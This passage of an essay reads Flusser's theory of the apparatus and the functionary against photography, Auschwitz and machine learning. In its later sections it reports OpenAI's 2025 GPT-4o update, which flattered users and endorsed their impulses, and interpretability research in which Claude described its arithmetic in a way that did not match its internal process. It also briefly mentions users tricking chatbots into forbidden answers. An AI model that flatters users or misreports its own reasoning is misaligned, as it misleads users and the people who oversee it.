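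Flusser sums up these four answers in the formula that freedom "equals playing against the apparatus". He admits that photographers give such answers only under philosophical questioning, and otherwise talk about making art or contributing to science. The answers are therefore his interpretation of their work, and they require different things of a photographer. The press photographer acts on the second. The fourth is an attitude, and a photographer could hold it and still take dull pictures.

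The formula has a serious logical problem, because freedom in this sense requires a photograph that the program did not contain. If the program contains every photograph the camera can take, no such photograph is possible. Yet Flusser's lexicon defines a photographer as someone who tries to take such a photograph.

One repair is to read "program" as the uses that manufacturers and the public expect. A camera can take pictures through a broken lens, but this use doesn't appear in the instructions or advertisements. A photographer who does this deliberately goes beyond the expected uses while staying within what the device can physically do. An accidental thumb over the lens is also unexpected, but it doesn't count, because Flusser wants chance to serve human intention. This reading fits his talk of pictures that nobody could foresee, but it gives up the idea of a fixed stock of combinations,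 since expectations differ from person to person and change over time.

Flusser himself offers the other repair in the fourth chapter, where he says a photographer may invent new camera categories or build a camera at home. Lenot found that Flusser added the home-made camera to the English version in 1984. The 2000 translation leaves it out, so most English readers have never seen it. Lenot thinks Flusser had the camera obscura in mind, and that he probably did not know of Miroslav Tichý, a Czech photographer who built his own cameras.

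A home-made camera solves the logical problem, because its pictures can fall outside the program of every commercial camera. But Flusser says that a photographer who builds one leaves the act of photographing and moves to the metaprogram, the level at which people program cameras. The new camera also has its own program and limits. Not every functionary has this option, since a tax clerk cannot build a private tax office the way a photographer can build a cardboard camera. Flusser became more hopeful about this route. In a 1989 talk, also in *Writings*, he said that "everyone can become a programmer", just as printing had allowed everyone to become literate.

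The first repair keeps more of the 1984 book, because most of its experimental photographers use ordinary cameras. The second explains how people can change the limits themselves. Neither allows a photographer to take pictures outside the full set that a given camera can produce, and Flusser should have dropped the claim that this is possible.

On Flusser's account, exhausting a program does not work as a third way of playing against it, though some readers treat it as one. A camera's program, on his account, already tends towards turning possibilities into pictures, so someone who helps it along is doing the functionary's job, however inventive the results. *Mixed or Misperceived Reality* (Zhou, Xi and Zhang, 2025) takes the opposing view in discussing the trio's artwork *Surreal Me*, in which participants choose the movements of a virtual body and then look out from its position through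 a drone's camera. The paper describes the humans and the software as exhausting the apparatus together, as people add movements and the software generates more.

Flusser also concedes that apparatuses automatically absorb attempts at liberation and use them to enrich their programs. If "program" means expected uses, this happens when an odd camera angle surprises people, other photographers copy it, and a few years later it appears in car advertisements. Freedom of this kind does not last, but it still has value, just as a new chess opening can win a tournament before everyone learns the reply. Sometimes the rebel even wants the attempt to be absorbed. A press photographer who smuggles pictures of hungry families into a newspaper would presumably be glad if it began to cover hunger regularly.

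### Auschwitz and responsibility

Before Flusser wrote about cameras, he used the term "functionary" in a darker sense. Bastos quotes an earlier book in which Flusser calls Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the extermination camps, "the functionary". Duarte, in *Auschwitz as Philosophical Device*, finds the remark that "all apparatuses are gas chambers" in the same book and connects such passages with the murder of Flusser's family.

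Flusser gives his fullest account in an essay from *Post-History*, translated into English as *The Ground We Tread* (2012). He argues that Auschwitz realized a possibility present in Western culture from the start, because that culture tends to turn everything, including people, into objects. He calls the SS "functionaries of an extermination apparatus" and says that their victims also functioned towards their own destruction, so that the two sides moved one another "like cogwheels". Once the camp was running, he says, its program developed automatically, escaped the control of the people who had set it up, and even contributed to their defeat.

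Flusser himself calls this intolerable and raises objections to it: the SS behaved like ordinary criminals when they took gold teeth from the dead, and Jews rose up in the Warsaw ghetto. He accepts both facts but says they miss the essence of the event, which he takes to be that people went on functioning in such an extreme situation. He even says that earlier Western atrocities, such as the enslavement of Africans, were crimes that broke Western rules, while Auschwitz followed from applying those rules. This contrast is hard to defend, because Western states protected slavery by law for centuries and Western morality had always condemned murder.

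A further objection is that the concept of the functionary excuses officials who understood what they were doing. By Flusser's own definition, a functionary knows the input and the output, and at Auschwitz the input was people and the output was ashes. An official did not need to understand the chemistry of the gas to know that. Many officials also knew how the process worked, because they had designed it. The camp's leaders also kept more control over it than Flusser claims. In November 1944 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered the destruction of the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau. He wanted to hide the evidence, but the order shows that people at the top could still stop the killing there. The image of cogwheels is worse, because it equates guards who could have asked for a transfer with prisoners whom they would have shot for disobeying.

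Flusser's texts allow a partial reply. *The Ground We Tread* refers to people "directly or indirectly responsible", and extends the question of how to live after Auschwitz to everyone who takes part in Western culture. Flusser wants to explain how the camp was possible, which need not mean excusing it. He also opposes those who want to forget, because he thinks Auschwitz will recur in other forms unless people become fully conscious of it. In the 1984 book, functionaries act in bad faith, so they cannot plead ignorance.

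But if everyone in the West shares responsibility for Auschwitz, the concept no longer helps us distinguish Himmler from a railway clerk, or the clerk from someone born in 1950. To distinguish them, we have to ask what each person knew and could have done. Flusser's account of freedom is more useful here than his account of Auschwitz. If a photographer can play against a camera, an official can play against an office, by deliberately losing a list of names or warning a family the night before. Some officials did such things, and those who could have but didn't are responsible for that choice.

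## Comparisons with machine learning

Flusser wrote about "artificial intelligence" throughout the decade before his death in November 1991. Lenot, in *La caméra photographique est une intelligence artificielle*, found 28 original mentions in Flusser's French texts alone, and 19 and 23 more in two German books. They run from a lecture in Marseille in 1982 to one in Prague two days before he died. Tratnik's statement in *Flusser on Artificial Intelligence* that Flusser did not address the topic explicitly is therefore not quite right, although he never turned these remarks into a theory.

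### Flusser's own remarks

Flusser applied the term "artificial intelligence" to very different things. He called chimpanzees at typewriters "extraordinarily primitive artificial intelligences", and he considered a book a piece of artificial intelligence because it stores letters as bits of information. In a 1985 lecture in Aix-en-Provence, he said that the photographic camera is an artificial intelligence too. In a passage he added to the German photography book in 1989, he extended this to all apparatuses, on the grounds that they are calculating machines. When Flusser moves from cameras to AI, he is therefore applying a definition that gives no reason to think a camera and a neural network work alike.

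Flusser also wavered over how intelligent such machines were. *Does AI Have a Future?* (Raley and Samolsky, 2023) traces this through his late books. The chapter was in page proof by July 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In *Does Writing Have a Future?* (1987), Flusser calls the machines that now do our counting "stupider but far faster" than people, and too stupid to decode letters, "perhaps only for the time being". Yet in the same book he predicts that artificial intelligences will speak, produce a continuous program of new poems and "make better history than we do".

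Part of the contradiction disappears once we know what Flusser meant by history. He thought writing created history by arranging events in lines, and a fast machine might arrange events better than a person without understanding them. But he also says the machines will have a historical consciousness far superior to ours, which is hard to reconcile with their being stupid. Raley and Samolsky trace the tension to the place of AI in his scheme, where it both takes over the work of writing and belongs to the technical images that replace writing. That explains why he wavered, but it doesn't settle which view is correct. His caution about the letters was wise, because language models now read them very well.

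*Into the Universe of Technical Images* (1985) is more hopeful. Flusser first foresees an unpleasant choice between humanizing artificial intelligences and turning people into apparatuses. He then suggests that the choice may not arise, because people and machines will merge into one unit, as the photographer and the camera are already beginning to do, and people will become freer as their computers become more competent. Only people, he argues, can say "no" to all of it. He also imagines a society modeled on Plato's, with robots as slaves, artificial intelligences as artists and every human being as a philosopher. But he doubts that it could make anyone happy, since "robots cannot do our suffering for us" and he thinks happiness requires suffering.

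### The user as functionary

Tratnik applies the concept of the functionary to people who use language models, image generators and decision-support systems. These users choose among outputs and feel autonomous, but they act within "a logic they did not create and cannot interrogate". These systems gain authority because they work, or appear to, rather than because anyone understands them.

Being unable to see inside a model matters less when the user can check its result. A shopkeeper who asks a model for a formula to add up a column of sales can test it on three rows. A loan applicant whom a bank rejects because of a model's score has nothing to test and must accept the result. The bank is partly responsible for this, since it could give reasons or let a person review the case.

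In *Vilém Flusser's Media Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou Haining compares the AI user to another of Flusser's figures, the "permutator", a writer who rearranges ready-made language instead of creating from inner experience. On this reading, people who prompt a model no longer write word by word but pick from what it generates. The comparison suits someone who asks for ten opening lines and keeps the third, but it is less apt for a historian who gives the model twenty pages of her own draft and disputes its criticisms one by one.

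Zhou bases the comparison on Flusser's remarks on programmed thinking. Religious commandments and laws tell people "you should do this", whereas a computer program consists of "if this, then do that" statements, which leave no place for moral demands. Society then divides into "priests", who can read the code, and "believers", who cannot.

Flusser's account of programming fits the software of the 1980s, whose programmers wrote each rule, better than it fits a neural network. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network's layers successively combine these lists using stored numbers called weights, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. During training, a procedure compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token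 more probable. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can continue texts it has never met, though no programmer has written rules for doing so. People then steer the finished model with ordinary sentences, many of which say "you should", so instructions again take the form of commandments. The model's developers cannot interpret its weights much better than its users can.

Flusser also held that computers simulate the brain. In the passage Zhou uses, computers work with ones and zeros because nerve cells either fire or don't, and the brain projects its own function of giving meaning onto an outside device. Zhou concludes that AI is an external projection of the brain. But a payroll computer also uses ones and zeros, and it isn't usually considered a model of the brain. Engineers prefer two states because inexpensive circuits can tell them apart reliably. If a neural network resembles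 a brain, it does so through its many weighted connections, which a decimal computer could simulate just as well.

### Who cannot see inside

Flusser called the camera a black box, and Tratnik thinks this anticipates deep learning with remarkable precision, since even the creators of a neural network cannot easily interpret it. An article in Flusser Studies' *Vilém Flusser and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also calls AI models opaque to both users and developers. But a camera is not opaque to its designers, who can explain every spring in it because they put each one there for a purpose. The developers of a model choose the layout of the network, the training text and the training procedure, and can explain all three, but they do not choose the weights, which determine what the model does.

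In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of such opacity. A company may keep its algorithm secret. The people affected may lack the technical training to read it. Or the algorithm may have learned from so much data, in so many dimensions, that its workings do not match any steps a person would reason through. One of her examples is a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. It does not divide the task into steps a person might use, such as looking for a loop or a horizontal bar.

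The camera is opaque to Flusser's photographer only because he lacks training. Commercial models can also be opaque because their developers keep the weights secret. Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect every number in it, but even a trained expert who does so cannot tell from the numbers why the model recommended one word over another. Flusser's claim that nobody can see through the apparatus is therefore truer of neural networks than of the cameras he wrote about, although he made it for a different reason, that nobody could exhaust a camera's possible pictures.

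The contrast between cameras and networks is also weakening. According to another essay in the same issue of Flusser Studies, a recent Samsung Galaxy phone adds details that its lens never captured to a photograph of the moon.

Blom and Fuller (2024), in *A Filter Theory of Photography*, describe the inside of such systems without mentioning Flusser. Yellow glass in front of a lens is a thin filter that changes the light once, for example by darkening a blue sky. A neural network is a "thick" filter with many layers. It compresses its data into a latent space, where items that the network treats as similar lie close together. The dimensions of this space may not correspond to anything people can perceive, which helps explain Burrell's third kind of opacity. Still, Blom and Fuller think audits or reverse engineering can make these processes "partially interrogable".

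Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside trained networks, has confirmed this. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic, examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could reach the right answer, Austin, through a memorized link between the two cities or through an intermediate step, Texas. The researchers built a substitute for parts of the network, with components that were easier to label, and traced how these components affected one another. They found an intermediate group that responded to Texas, along with a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the activity for Texas in the original model with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

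This is much closer to what Flusser called "whitening" the black box than his own criticism of photographs was, because the researchers changed one thing inside the system and watched the output follow. The method is also laborious and incomplete, and it gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A user cannot get around the problem by asking the model, either. When the researchers had it add 36 and 59, one path inside estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

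According to Lenot's *Introduction*, the editorial to the 2026 special issue, Flusser's publisher Andreas Müller-Pohle has gone further and called AI systems "super black boxes" whose processes are unpredictable as well as hidden. Some of this unpredictability is deliberate. The software that runs a language model usually picks the next token by a random draw from the probabilities, like a throw of Flusser's dice but with very many unequal faces. Developers can switch the draw off, and the same prompt will then usually give the same answer, although nobody could have predicted it.

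### Recombination and discovery

In an essay for *Artforum*, Flusser distinguished "true" creativity, which produces radically new ideas, from "variational" creativity, which makes new combinations of given elements within a closed system. Tratnik places AI in the second group. She argues that a model's outputs may surprise us, but they only realize options already latent in the model.

A model with 100,000 possible tokens has a finite number of possible 1,000-token texts, 100,000^1,000 or 10^5,000. These include every proof that fits into 1,000 tokens, whether or not anyone has thought of it, and a higher limit would include longer proofs. Human mathematicians' papers are among the same possible texts. So the finiteness of a program doesn't show that it contains no discoveries.

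For every correct proof, a list of all possible texts of 1,000 tokens contains an enormous number of false ones and far more gibberish, so the intelligence lies in finding the proof rather than in making the list. A monkey typing tokens at random would produce one particular text of that length with a probability of 1 in 10^5,000. If a trained model gave each successive token of the text a probability of 99%, the chance would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, and a program that checks proofs could discard the failures. The figure of 99% is only an illustration, but it shows that two models able to produce exactly the same texts may differ completely in which ones they make likely.

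Blom and Fuller use a related idea when they place each image in a "phase space" of all possible images, which covers every variation of colour and brightness at every pixel. Flusser's concept of program would be more useful if it included probabilities. It would then describe a particular camera or model, rather than everything that a grid of dots or a string of tokens could contain.

AI systems had made discoveries of this kind by late 2026. On 23 November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are almost the same, except that the determinant subtracts half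 of its terms while the permanent adds them all. There are quick ways to compute the determinant, but the proofs show that no comparable method exists for the permanent of a table of ordinary numbers, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs outgrows every fixed power of the table's size.

Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. A mathematician can therefore inspect the proofs and be sure of the result without knowing how the model found it.

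Tratnik could answer that a proof is still variational because it follows from axioms and introduces nothing that "could not be derived from what came before", but this is true of every proof, including prize-winning ones. If only a new way of thinking counts as true creativity, then most human work is variational too, and the distinction no longer separates people from apparatuses.

Flusser's own standard would be easier for a machine to meet. In the same group of essays, he says that new information comes about "by mistake, or, if you prefer, by pure chance". Tratnik therefore wonders whether hallucinations, errors in which a model presents something false as fact, might approach invention. Some are improbable, but a made-up court case in a lawyer's brief is wrong, and it becomes useful only if somebody notices it and finds a purpose for it. Some artists look for such purposes. The French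 artist Lionel Bayol-Thémines repeats carefully worded prompts on models installed on his own computer, where the restrictions of online services don't apply, until he gets an aberrant image. He chooses which accidents to keep, which satisfies Flusser's demand that chance should serve a human intention.

### Whether the apparatus learns

Tratnik also writes that Flusser's apparatus "does not evolve; it does not learn", and merely executes. This fits a single camera, which takes its thousandth picture in the same way as its first, but not Flusser's account of the camera industry, which uses what people do with one model to design the next. Cubitt writes in *What is a photograph?* that, from the apparatus's perspective, society is only a feedback mechanism for improving its functions. In a 1984 lecture on art and the computer, Flusser warned that elections, strikes and revolutions would improve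 the programs they opposed, because any behaviour against a program would serve as feedback for it.

Giraud, in *Ghosts in the Machine (the Anabasis hypothesis)*, quotes this warning and applies it to AI. He defines AI as an "algorithmic program", a vast complex of science, geopolitics, hardware, software, belief and capital, in which every interaction trains people to become more predictable. Because he thinks resistance only feeds the system, he recommends retreat, on the model of monasteries and of photographers who choose not to press the button. His definition is so wide that hardly anything falls outside it, so no observation could count against it. It also obscures the differences between kinds of resistance. A user who tricks a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer shows the developer what to repair, but a law against selling the chatbot to children also restricts what the developer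 may do.

Like a camera, a finished language model usually does not change with use. It can use whatever a person types into a conversation, but the conversation does not change its weights. The industry can still learn from users, since the developer may later train a new version on what they wrote or how they rated the answers. Flusser's account of feedback fits AI better than cameras, because camera engineers read market reports and then decided what to change, whereas users' ratings can alter a model's weights without anyone deciding what the model should learn from them.

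OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company traced the change partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, so the model became more agreeable. Nobody at OpenAI had intended this, which is what Flusser meant by a stupid and unintentional process. However, the company withdrew the update within days.

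### Developers as programmers or functionaries

Flusser argued that we should stop asking who owns an apparatus, and the situation of language model developers can be used to support this view. Developers know the training text that goes in and the answers that come out, but only partly understand what happens in between, so they fit his definition of the functionary better than the engineers at a camera factory do. They also work inside further programs, in Flusser's sense. A research team trains what its company wants, the company must satisfy investors and keep up with its rivals, and governments press their own companies to stay ahead of those abroad.

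Even people at the top may feel unable to change course alone. In September, *It's the End of the World as We Know It* (Open Humanities, 2026) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a global slowdown in AI development while Anthropic and OpenAI are moving toward stock market listings. It raises the possibility that the warnings are hype. They may also be sincere, because a company that slows down alone could lose its customers to competitors. On that view, a new owner in the same position would probably behave in much the same way.

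The case against Flusser is that owners still make choices that users cannot. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model, and users who disliked the decision could only complain or leave. A developer also decides what to train on and whether to publish the weights. Giraud uses Flusser's idea of nested programs but still treats ownership as important, stressing that a few private corporations design most AI applications. He cites a 2023 statement by four researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

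Hardware also matters more in machine learning than Flusser expected. He thought power was moving from those who own hard objects to those who control programs. But training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialized chips, and *The Generative AI Factory* traces the supply chain back through data centres and chip plants to the mines. Whoever owns these resources can decide who gets to write the program. Open-weight models weaken the owner's position in one respect, since a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

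AI developers are functionaries in that they do not fully understand how their models work, although they are also programmers because they can decide what to do with them. Flusser did not separate understanding from control when he said that the opacity of an apparatus lets it control its user. However, OpenAI's engineers took a flattering model offline without needing to interpret its weights.
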